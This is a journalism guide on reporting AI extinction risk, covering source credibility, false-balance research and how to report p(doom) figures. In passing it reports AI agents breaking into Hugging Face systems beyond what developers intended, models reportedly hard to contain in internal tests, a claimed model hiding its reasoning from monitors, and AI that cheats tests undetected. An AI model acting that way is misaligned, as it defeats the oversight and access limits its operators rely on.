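Academics are freer to disagree with a company, but given the 2019 findings, a university affiliation is not proof of independence. Many professors consult for AI companies, hold joint posts or hope for research funding. They may also never have seen the model in question. Reporters should ask an academic who says "AI can't do that" which model they last tried and when.

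Forecasters can turn a vague fear into a defined event with a deadline, though they usually know less about the technology. Before quoting a forecaster, a reporter can ask for a list of past predictions, including the wrong ones. The reporter can ask the same of anyone else who confidently predicts disaster or a plateau in AI progress.

Critics of the industry, including ethicists, sociologists and campaigners, are often the best sources on who profits and who is already being harmed, but they get little space. Activists appeared in only eight of Vicsek's 208 articles, and Barakat found that when the *New York Times* did quote people from outside industry, it usually cast them as sceptics or contrarians, regardless of what they had said. Reporters should ask a critic with expertise in labour law about labour law, rather than use the critic for a closing paragraph of general disapproval.

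Reporters can get beyond the usual names by looking up who wrote the research behind a claim and calling one of the less famous authors. They can also end each interview by asking which opponent the person takes most seriously. People on both sides of this dispute can generally name someone, and that person is more likely to be a good second source than someone chosen for having been on television.

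### Anonymous staff

Some insiders have good reasons to stay anonymous, since they could lose their jobs for describing a model the public hasn't seen. But anonymity hides most of what readers need to judge a source, so the reporter has to do more of the judging for them.

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models are safe to release. Mills attributed this to "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates." That is a lot of sources for a story of this kind. How much they prove depends on the claim:

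- *Staff at both companies are arguing about whether to release or even train new models.* Two dozen sources are strong evidence for this, and neither company denied it in the replies that Mills quoted.
- *Many employees think the models are too dangerous to release.* This is harder to establish. The two companies have thousands of employees between them, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. "Familiar with the internal debates" could also cover people who heard about them second-hand, and some of the sources were outside the companies.
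- *The models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.* This matters most and needs the most detail. A reader would want to know how many of the sources had seen the tests, what "contain" meant in them and whether any documents exist.
- *Models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."* An unnamed researcher said this, but it is a prediction and relies on no secret information. Bengio and others make similar arguments under their own names, so there was little reason to get this one anonymously.

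The report is about release and control, so it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that AI staff expect extinction. Mills printed substantial replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and it pointed to delays in training a recent model. A reporter could ask how long those delays lasted and what they cost.

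About five hours after the Axios story, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) repeated its claims. Repeating an anonymous report adds no corroboration because it brings no new witness. Raw Story also turned doubts about safety into secret terror. Newsrooms that can't reach the original sources should credit the first report, keep its qualifications and say that they haven't confirmed it.

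A reporter can tell readers a good deal about anonymous sources without identifying them. Here is an invented example: "Nine current employees described the tests; four had taken part in them. They asked for anonymity because the company forbids staff to discuss unreleased models. Six of the nine own shares in it." This answers most of the questions that "sources familiar with" leaves open. Anonymity is generally much better suited to accounts of what people saw than to opinions and probabilities, which plenty of people will give under their own names.

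### The argument that warnings are marketing

Bode (2026) makes the harshest version of the marketing argument in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. He argues that doomsday talk helps technology companies by exaggerating what their software can do, making it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, distancing executives from their own bad decisions and distracting the public from corruption. In his view, the press goes along because the story brings clicks without requiring anyone to challenge wealth and power. Lennard makes a similar case.

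The claim that extinction warnings are marketing is plausible for some executives, and a reporter can investigate it. If a chief executive warns of extinction in public while lobbying against binding safety rules, that conflict is worth reporting. The marketing explanation looks weaker if the executive supports rules that would cost their own company more than its rivals.

The argument works much less well for everyone else. Some of Mills's sources thought the companies should stop training new models entirely, and others feared that executives would put profit before safety. Saying so would be a very strange way to advertise. Even LeCun, who has no sympathy for the warnings, thinks they are terrible marketing. Ball shares most of Bode's irritation but believes that many of the people giving warnings are sincere, including Coxon. He also quotes the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point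 that talk of existential threats may act as a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not." This is a better version of the argument because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives.

Bode also describes the claim under discussion as the belief that software has become sentient and is thinking about killing everyone. Most people who worry about extinction don't believe that, and the argument from badly chosen goals doesn't depend on it. A reporter who quotes Bode's attack should first tell readers what his targets actually claim.

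Sceptics have commercial interests as well. LeCun runs an AI company, and rules that slowed development could cost it money. Writers who attack the coverage also earn part of their living from the dispute. Bode opens his essay by asking for paid subscriptions, just as Soares and Yudkowsky have a book to sell. These are ordinary ways of earning a living, and readers can learn very little from them about who is right. But even an accurate article is unfair if it mentions only one side's income.

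### The argument about funders and ideology

Another charge is that the warnings come from a small, well-funded movement whose members share unusual beliefs. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book on the press and Big Tech, traces the warnings to effective altruism and the overlapping rationality movement, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong. She argues that three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, are responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, and that the press seldom mentions them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, received more than half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency donation in 2021.

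Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the person's work. These are good questions, and they apply equally to someone who predicts that AI will cure all disease. But her own essay shows the danger of asking only about the source. She calls the movement's scenarios "riddled with holes" but adds that the validity of the claims hardly matters any more, although that is what matters most to a reader who wants to know whether AI could kill them.

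Émile Torres makes a more radical argument in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026). Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, wrote a great deal about existential risk and now accuses journalists of giving its members a platform without understanding what they want. Torres calls the ideology TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says its ultimate aim is a "cosmic posthuman utopia" in which digital beings spread through the universe. In this account, the major AI companies began as attempts to create that utopia, and profit became important later.

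Torres thinks human beings would almost certainly die out even if a superintelligence did exactly what its TESCREAL makers wanted, because posthumans would replace them. This is a warning about extinction, so grouping Torres with people who think extinction is a fantasy would be an easy but serious mistake for reporters to make. Torres's view also conflicts with Bode's account, in which executives say things they don't believe in order to make money. Torres thinks the beliefs are sincere and that they are the problem.

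The ideology can affect what a source's words mean, which is the best reason to ask about it. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Torres says it covers anything that would prevent the posthuman utopia. Many people now use the term without that future in mind. But if a source gives a 20 percent chance of "existential catastrophe," a reporter should ask whether that includes a world in which eight billion people live comfortably but never leave Earth, which most readers wouldn't call a catastrophe.

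One reply to the ideological charge is that people who think a danger is serious will naturally give money to reduce it, so shared funding may result from shared belief as well as cause it. The movement also can't account for all the concern. Neither Hinton nor Bengio is among the leading figures Weiss-Blatt lists, and the 2023 survey found similar concern among AI researchers who had hardly thought about the subject. The network isn't all on one side, either. Weiss-Blatt contrasts optimists who build AI with doomsayers who try to stop them, but she also quotes the head of LessWrong boasting that its ideas had influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

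Shared funding and reading do have one effect that reporters should take seriously, which is that several sources may amount to fewer than they seem. Statisticians can put this in a formula. If *n* people make estimates and their errors go together with a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent sources. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true correlation among AI safety researchers. The same calculation applies to five sceptics who trained in the same laboratory. A reporter who has three worried sources from organisations with the same main donor would learn more from one worried person outside that group than from a fourth inside it.

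### When a motive matters

Having one of these motives does not make an expert's argument wrong. A locksmith who says your front door is easy to open wants to sell you a lock, but you can test the claim by trying the door. Anyone with the right training can examine Bengio's point that testing may favour AI that cheats without getting caught, so its strength does not depend on who pays him.

Motive matters much more when readers have to take someone's word. If an employee says that an unreleased model hid its reasoning from the people monitoring it, almost nobody outside the company can check, so the employee's honesty, position and finances become part of the evidence. The same goes for a company spokesperson who says that the model is under control. Reporters can therefore sort quotes by whether the speaker is reporting something they know or making an argument. Ball describes a CNN interview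 in which Coxon, asked how AI could lead to extinction, pointed to the OpenAI hacking case, which was already public. Ball remarks that he himself could have told the same story without any inside knowledge. If so, viewers should have judged it as they would the same argument from Ball, regardless of Coxon's old job.

### Describing a source in one sentence

Labels such as "AI expert" and "industry insider" tell readers to be impressed without telling them why. A good description says what the person knows, who pays them and, where there is one, what their record looks like. These people are invented:

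- "Ana Ruiz, who has tested this model for its developer since March, owns shares in the company and has never worked on forecasting."
- "Tom Adeyemi, who left the company's safety team in 2025 and still holds shares, predicted in 2023 that AI would cause a deadly cyberattack within two years, which did not happen."
- "Li Brandt, a professor of computer security who has broken two similar monitoring systems, gets a third of her research money from a rival AI company."
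- "Sam Okafor runs a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in AI development and gets most of its income from one donor in the effective altruism movement."
- "Ines Varga, whose AI company would lose business under the proposed rules, said in 2022 that chatbots would never write usable software."

The failed predictions belong there because both speakers are making new ones. If Adeyemi were only describing a test he had run, it would be unfair to mention his 2023 forecast. Radio and television reporters who have room for only one detail should choose the interest most relevant to the claim.

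The easiest way to be fair is to ask every expert the same questions before the interview: who employs them, whether they own shares or options in any AI company, who funds their work, and what they have predicted before. Some will refuse to answer. The reporter can then print "She declined to say whether she owns shares in the company", provided the reporter also asked experts who are sceptical of the risk.

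## Giving each view its due weight

A reporter can pick well-qualified sources, disclose all their interests and still mislead readers about how many experts agree with each of them. Most of the research on this problem concerns climate change and vaccines, where quoting one expert on each side made well-established findings look doubtful. Reporters can correct this by telling readers that nearly all the experts are on one side. Experts are more divided on AI extinction as a whole, but a story about it usually contains several claims. Experts nearly agree on some of these and differ widely on others, so the reporter needs to weigh the views on each claim separately.

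### How researchers found false balance

The best-known evidence comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). They searched four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned global warming. They found 3,543 stories, drew a random sample of 636, and coded how each treated the causes of warming. Only 340 of the sampled stories dealt with causes.

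| Treatment of causes | Share of the 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human influence and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human influence | 35.29% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |
| Human influence only | 5.88% |

The top figure amounts to 179 stories, or 28 percent of the sample, so it would be wrong to quote it as "more than half of climate coverage." Still, the typical story about human influence on the climate suggested that scientists were evenly split, when they had largely agreed for most of those years.

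In 1988 and 1989, most of the newspapers' stories emphasised human influence on the climate. Balanced coverage became normal from 1990, when climate policy had become political and a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople had started to challenge the findings in public. Some of the doubt was spread deliberately. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, in which industry opponents of climate action proposed to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Such campaigns can easily exploit reporters who automatically give both sides equal weight, and anyone with money and a position on AI could try the same thing.

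Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at what the stories said should be done. Of 367 relevant stories, 78 percent gave balanced attention to cautious and urgent approaches, which Boykoff and Boykoff also counted as bias. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, rightly objects that this confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. Scientists can measure whether people are warming the planet, but a choice between voluntary and mandatory emissions cuts also depends on costs, fairness and politics, and a newspaper should report a range of views on those.

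### What changed after 2004

Climate coverage improved a great deal. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, studied 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90 percent reflected the scientific consensus, about 6 percent were falsely balanced, and 4 percent dismissed or played down human influence.

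The fall from 53 to 6 percent probably exaggerates the change. The later study covered different newspapers and included editorials and letters, which the earlier one left out. It also seems to have counted articles that took human influence for granted while discussing something else, such as an emissions bill. But these differences can hardly explain a drop that large. McAllister and colleagues think it is time to retire the general claim that the press treats climate science as a debate between equals. They note that people had cited the 2004 paper 808 times since 2016, often as evidence of a continuing problem. Anyone who cites it to show how the press handles science today is relying on articles at least 24 years old.

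Accuracy also varied widely between newspapers. In Canada, 97 percent of the *Toronto Star*'s articles were accurate, but only 71 percent of the *National Post*'s were. False balance still occurs in coverage of other subjects. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, finds it in coverage of a September 2025 announcement, where reporters presented the American president's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

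### What balance does to readers

Experiments can test whether false balance misleads readers, which content analysis can't show. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke used the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read an article that presented claims for and against a link, only the claims against, only the claims for, or an unrelated subject. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. This perceived division statistically accounted for their lower certainty. In a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012), readers of the balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

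An obvious solution is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter quotes differing views but also says how much evidence and expert support each one has. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave this solution a hard test. He used real answers from a panel of leading American economists:

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
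|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Each of the 393 participants saw the exact figures for one statement. Some also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and they knew how Koehler had chosen the comments. Everyone therefore had the information needed to ignore the false impression of a tie.

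On the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who read the two comments thought there was much less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the figures did. They were also less willing to say the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On wages and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided, the comments made very little difference.

This result is the most useful one for AI coverage because it suggests that quoting one expert on each side does harm mainly where experts agree. If so, opposing quotes on the likelihood of extinction may do little harm, while opposing quotes on whether a documented incident took place could do a lot. Nobody in the experiment read about AI, though, and Koehler warns that the effect may differ between topics.

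Koehler's experiments with film reviews also contain evidence of the opposite error, which is to make experts look more united than they are. In one, 277 people saw how many critics had liked, disliked or been lukewarm about each of ten films. Those who saw only the counts rated the critics' general agreement at 3.6 on average. The rating was 2.5 when Koehler added the most positive and the most negative review of each film, and 4.5 when he added two typical reviews instead. A reporter who quotes only two reasonable people in the middle of the AI debate can mislead readers in the same way.

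### What helps, and what doesn't

Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that weight-of-evidence reporting works quite well, a more encouraging result than Koehler's. In three experiments on climate change, reading a contrarian's arguments made people think that experts agreed less, even when the mainstream view was also presented and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. When people then read a statement about the weight of evidence, their perception of expert agreement did not drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, the researchers see such statements as a promising way to include fringe views without making a consensus look controversial.

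The two findings are compatible. Koehler compared people who had the figures and the quotes with people who had only the figures, so he measured how much the quotes still distorted people's views when they also had the figures. A statement can leave readers better informed without completely cancelling the effect of the quotes. Its form may matter too, because a plain statement that nearly all experts reject a claim is harder to overlook than a row of percentages.

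Adding more guests from the majority side doesn't seem to reduce the harm done by false balance. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments in which 887 people watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Some versions had three advocates of vaccination and three deniers, and others had five advocates and one denier. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the denier reduced the harm to viewers' attitudes, even when all the guests spoke. A short warning about false balance before the discussion did reduce it. The participants were mostly well-educated students, so the warning may work less well on other people.

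Quoting experts in proportion to their numbers is impractical. To represent the economists' views on the carbon tax accurately, a reporter would have to quote about 46 supporters for every opponent. One plain sentence stating the balance of opinion takes less space and, on this evidence, is more effective.

Some experiments have not found that conflict between experts misleads people. Koehler describes a 2004 study in which adding a dissenting expert to a climate story had no reliable effect, and a 2012 study in which a pair of conflicting articles raised readers' uncertainty about one issue and lowered it about another. *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) also describes earlier research on communicating uncertainty as inconsistent. False balance probably does mislead people, but the effect is modest and depends on the subject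 and presentation. In Koehler's film studies, the effect was largest when people had to rate the quotes, which made them pay attention to them. Quotes are meant to be the vivid part of a newspaper story, so a reporter shouldn't expect a statistic late in the story to correct the impression they leave.

### Why the climate comparison only partly fits

Comparisons with climate science don't fit the AI dispute as a whole, although both camps like to compare themselves with climate scientists. People who fear extinction sometimes treat sceptics as the new climate deniers, and sceptics can answer that the people predicting doom are the fringe.

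Decades of measurements of temperatures, gases and natural influences show that people are warming the planet, and about 97 percent of the relevant experts agree. Extinction by AI can only be forecast, because the systems that might cause it don't exist yet, and the people who disagree about it include winners of the same scientific prizes. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science reporting, quotes the journalist Boyce Rensberger, who recommends "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence." The essay adds that science isn't a popularity contest. Rensberger's advice works well for climate change, where expert opinion and the evidence point the same way. The evidence on extinction is indirect, so a reporter has to give readers both the range of expert opinion and the main reasons behind it, without presenting that range as proof.

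False balance is still possible, and it can favour either camp. Suppose a programme pairs a typical AI researcher, who puts the risk at 5 percent, with someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone. Viewers may think such certainty is about as common as moderate concern. If the second guest instead puts the risk at zero, the programme makes complete dismissal seem more common than it is. Pairing the two extreme guests leaves out the typical researcher.

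News reports can overstate expert agreement in either direction. "Scientists warn that AI will destroy humanity" and "Experts dismiss AI doomsday fears" both present the view of some experts as the view of all. A newsroom that has learned from climate coverage to avoid false balance may be especially prone to this error, since it has good reasons to distrust two-sided stories and may look for a consensus that doesn't exist.

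### Weighting one claim at a time

*AI agents have broken into systems that their developers never meant them to enter.* This claim is close to climate attribution, because there are records of what happened. The experts quoted on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face largely agreed on the facts, but not on what the break-in means. A reporter can state the facts in their own voice without finding someone to deny them, but interpretations belong in quotes. LeCun said the agents did what people had asked them to do, so a reporter who hasn't seen the instructions takes a side even by writing that the agents "acted against instructions".

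Nobody has tested whether current methods would control a superintelligence, because none exists. Leading sceptics don't defend the claim that they would. LeCun, Kapoor and Narayanan expect safety methods to need more work, and Jordan rejects the concept of superintelligence. It would therefore be a mistake to look for one expert who supports the claim and another who disputes it. Experts disagree about whether better methods will arrive before anyone needs them, and a reporter should give both sides room on that question.

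A reporter should first clarify the claim that extinction is likely this decade, since "this decade" could mean by 2030 or within ten years. On either reading, this was a minority view in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years was 5 percent. The risk over ten years can't be higher than the risk over a hundred, so at least half of respondents, if consistent, would have put the ten-year risk at 5 percent or less. Serious concern about the longer term was common, though. A reporter should therefore describe Soares's forecast as a minority view and explain his reasons, without suggesting that other researchers see no danger.

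The criticism made of Boykoff and Boykoff applies in full to the claim that governments should slow AI development. Someone who fears extinction may still oppose a slowdown because a rival country would carry on developing AI. AI researchers can explain what a slowdown would involve, but they have no special authority over how much risk a society should accept. Elected politicians, workers and people who might benefit from faster medical research all belong in this part of the story.

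Three of these claims can easily end up in one sentence, such as "After its agents ran wild, experts say AI could soon wipe us out and must be stopped." The forecast then seems more credible because the break-in is documented, and one policy seems inevitable because of the forecast. Writers also make the opposite mistake when they point out that extinction is speculative and leave readers thinking the incidents were speculative too.

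### What broadcasters' rules require

British broadcasters must treat controversial subjects with due impartiality. The Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, the British media regulator, defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. The Code doesn't require broadcasters to give every view equal time or include every argument, although people who complain about false balance sometimes blame the impartiality rule. On major matters of political controversy or current public policy, broadcasters must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight, either in one programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. They must not misrepresent views or facts.

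Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, news should give "due weight to events, opinion and main strands of argument," but a minority view need not get the same weight as a prevailing consensus. Koehler quotes a 2014 statement on science coverage by the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, about "attempting to establish where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and making that clear to audiences. An earlier Trust report had suggested that some of the BBC's science coverage suffered from false balance, and the BBC began running workshops for its reporters. Under a similar rule in its ethics handbook, reporters at the American broadcaster NPR acknowledge when the evidence in a controversy weighs heavily on one side.

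These rules fit with weighting each claim separately. A programme on whether to slow AI development deals with public policy and needs a wide range of views, while a report on what happened at Hugging Face needs accuracy above all. The rules are less helpful on forecasts of extinction, because they don't explain how a producer should find the weight of agreement when experts' estimates range from almost no risk to near certainty. Whether to leave out someone who expects extinction, or someone who laughs at the idea, remains a matter of judgment. Even a rare view may be "significant" if nobody has answered the argument for it.

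### A procedure for reporters

1. Write each claim in the story as a separate sentence. For a forecast, include the event and the deadline.
2. Decide whether the claim is about what has happened, what would happen or what people should do.
3. If it has happened, check the records and state the result. Someone who denies it needs evidence to get space.
4. If it is a forecast, find the best survey and give the middle estimate, the spread and the year. If there is no suitable survey, tell readers so.
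5. If it is about what people should do, look beyond AI researchers.
6. Put each source's place in the field next to the quote, not several paragraphs later.
7. Ask a colleague who hasn't followed the story to read the draft and guess how many of 20 other AI researchers would agree with each person quoted. If the guesses are far from what the surveys suggest, rewrite it.

The last step uses a question Koehler asked his participants. It takes about two minutes and tests the impression a story leaves, which counting quotes doesn't.

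Here is one paragraph written three ways. Maya Lind and Paul Osei are invented, but the survey and the break-in are real. This version is falsely balanced:

> Maya Lind, who studies AI safety, says AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. Paul Osei, a professor of computer security, calls that science fiction. Experts are evenly split, so the public must decide whom to believe.

Both sources may have said exactly that, but the 2023 survey doesn't show a profession split down the middle over Lind's forecast. The next version overstates agreement:

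> Scientists are warning that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. "We are running out of time," said Maya Lind, who studies AI safety. Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton has also raised the alarm, and hundreds of experts have signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

The word "probably" is misleading here because neither Hinton's 10 percent estimate nor the signed statement supports Lind's forecast. A reporter could write an equally misleading paragraph by starting with "Scientists have dismissed fears" and citing LeCun and Jordan alongside Osei.

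A properly weighted version is longer:

> Maya Lind, who studies AI safety, thinks AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. Most estimates in a 2023 survey of AI researchers were far lower. The middle estimate was a 5 percent chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, within 100 years, though about four in ten respondents gave at least 10 percent. Only 15 percent of invited researchers took part, and views may have changed since. Lind points to July's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Paul Osei, a professor of computer security, agrees that the break-in was serious but thinks better precautions would have prevented it. Nobody has been able to test whether today's safety methods would control AI far more capable than people.

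A radio bulletin has no room for all of this, but one sentence can state a person's view and how it compares with those of most researchers: "Maya Lind thinks AI will probably kill everyone within ten years, a much higher estimate than most AI researchers gave when surveyed in 2023."

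## Reporting probabilities and uncertainty

People who fear an AI catastrophe often give its probability as a percentage, and reporters like percentages because they are short and sound exact. Since 2025, prominent people in AI have given figures of 10, 20 and 25 percent, mostly for different outcomes. One was the probability of everybody dying within ten years, another of AI taking over at some unstated time, and a third of things going "really, really badly." A reporter who prints such a number has to say what it is a probability of, and shouldn't present it as a measurement.

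### What a p(doom) figure is

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The phrase began as online shorthand in the rationality movement and reached the news in 2023. The figure is a degree of belief. Researchers work out a car's crash rate by counting crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes of this kind to count. Someone who says 10 percent would be about as surprised by the catastrophe as by drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Grey and Segerie note that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom). Each estimate depends on what the person thinks about the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of controlling AI and the likely response of governments.

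The choice of method can change an estimate enormously. A reader replying to Matthew's post *AI might kill everyone* on the Effective Altruism Forum started from the fact that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction over ten years. The reader thought humans were much hardier than other mammals and settled on about 1 in 10 million, which is a million times lower than 10 percent. This is a poor way to estimate the risk from AI, because no other mammal has tried to build machines smarter than itself. But anyone who says 10 percent should be able to explain why their estimate is so far above that base rate.

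### What must accompany the number

1. *The event.* In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building powerful AI. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and neither is an estimate of extinction.
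2. *The time limit.* Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The story gives no date, so readers can't tell whether he means this decade or this millennium.
3. *Any conditions.* An estimate may assume that companies carry on as they are, or that superintelligence arrives at all.
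4. *Whose estimate it is.* This includes whether it is the person's own opinion or a blend of other people's.
5. *How the person reached it.* Victoria Krakovna, also of Google DeepMind, once answered "like 20 percent or something," off the top of her head. The interviewer had asked about the chance that she herself would die from AI before 2100.

The last item matters because the same number can come from different beliefs. Suppose two people both put the risk this decade at 10 percent. One thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The other is certain it will arrive and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe. If a company built superintelligence tomorrow, the first person's estimate would rise to 50 percent, while the second person's would stay at 10 percent.

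### Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade." Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the post at length. Hubinger's estimate has a clear event and deadline, and he gave it as his personal view. He added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how AI might kill everyone. He also gave only a minimum, so his actual estimate could be 12 percent or 60 percent.

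Other outlets altered these details. The headline on Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes the figure to the wrong researcher and moves the deadline forward by about six years, although the article gets both right. The summary of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds the condition "without proper safeguards," which Hubinger had not attached to his number. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omits the deadline. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reduced the estimate to a "non-zero chance," which doesn't convey how large the risk is.

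Hinton's best-known figure, 10 to 20 percent, has changed meaning as reporters repeated it. In a 2025 interview he gave it as the chance that AI will take over, with no deadline, and called it "just a wild guess," according to TechSpot. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described it as his estimate that AI causes human extinction. Hinton had explained in 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50 percent, but that other people thought it lower, and 10 to 20 percent took account of the opinions of everyone he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the first half of that explanation. If the figure partly summarizes his colleagues' views, a reporter who lists it beside their estimates counts some opinions twice.

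In September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well," according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two figures leave no room for a mediocre future, which suggests a rough division rather than a calculation. The 25 percent is not an extinction estimate, since it presumably includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. Windows Central nonetheless called it a chance of "AI dooming us all." Reporters can't take an extinction estimate from Amodei's long January 2026 essay on AI's dangers either. He wrote there that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood," in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

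| Person | Figure | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |

Amodei's number is the largest, but he could easily be the least worried of these people. Extinction within ten years is only one way for things to go really badly, so Hubinger's answer to Amodei's question must be higher than his answer to his own. It could be 70 percent, and Amodei's figure for extinction within ten years could be 3 percent. Grey and Segerie nevertheless list twelve people's estimates, from 99.9 percent down to zero, and then warn that many of them have no time frame and that definitions of doom differ. The warning is correct, but it means that many of the estimates in the list can't be meaningfully compared.

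### Converting between time spans

Reporters sometimes want to compare a ten-year figure with a one-year figure. If the risk is the same every year, and P is the chance over n years, the chance in any one year is:

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For 10 percent in ten years, this is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent a year. Dividing by ten gives 1 percent, which is slightly too low because ten years at 1 percent add up to only 9.6 percent. A shorter deadline raises the annual figure. Ten percent by the end of 2030, as in Chen's headline, is about 2.6 percent a year, two and a half times what Hubinger's minimum implies.

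Assuming a constant risk is reasonable for lightning but almost certainly wrong for AI. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little danger, but he fears later ones. If the risk were zero for five years and constant for the next five, it would have to be about 2.1 percent a year in the second five to reach the same total. A story that said he sees "a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone next year" would therefore attribute to him a view he seems to reject. Reporters can use the conversion to check whether two statements are consistent, but they shouldn't print the result as anyone's opinion.

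### How readers take uncertainty

Editors may worry that admitting uncertainty makes a story look weak. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it reduces trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. This is reassuring for editors who want to print Hinton's "10 to 20 percent," although his range is a guess about the future and the experiments used facts that could in principle be measured.

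Describing probabilities in words causes a further problem, because people disagree about what the words mean. The IPCC gives its terms fixed definitions, such as at least 90 percent for "very likely" and at most 10 percent for "very unlikely." *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that members of the public, sampled in 24 countries, consistently took these terms to mean something closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range next to the word brought their interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions.

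In *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2022), Mislavsky and Gaertig found that people tend to average two advisers' numerical probabilities, but when both advisers call an event "likely", people tend to conclude that it is very likely. A news story that quotes three researchers who all call extinction "a real possibility" may therefore leave readers more alarmed than any of the three. None of this research was about AI, but there is no obvious reason why readers would treat AI differently.

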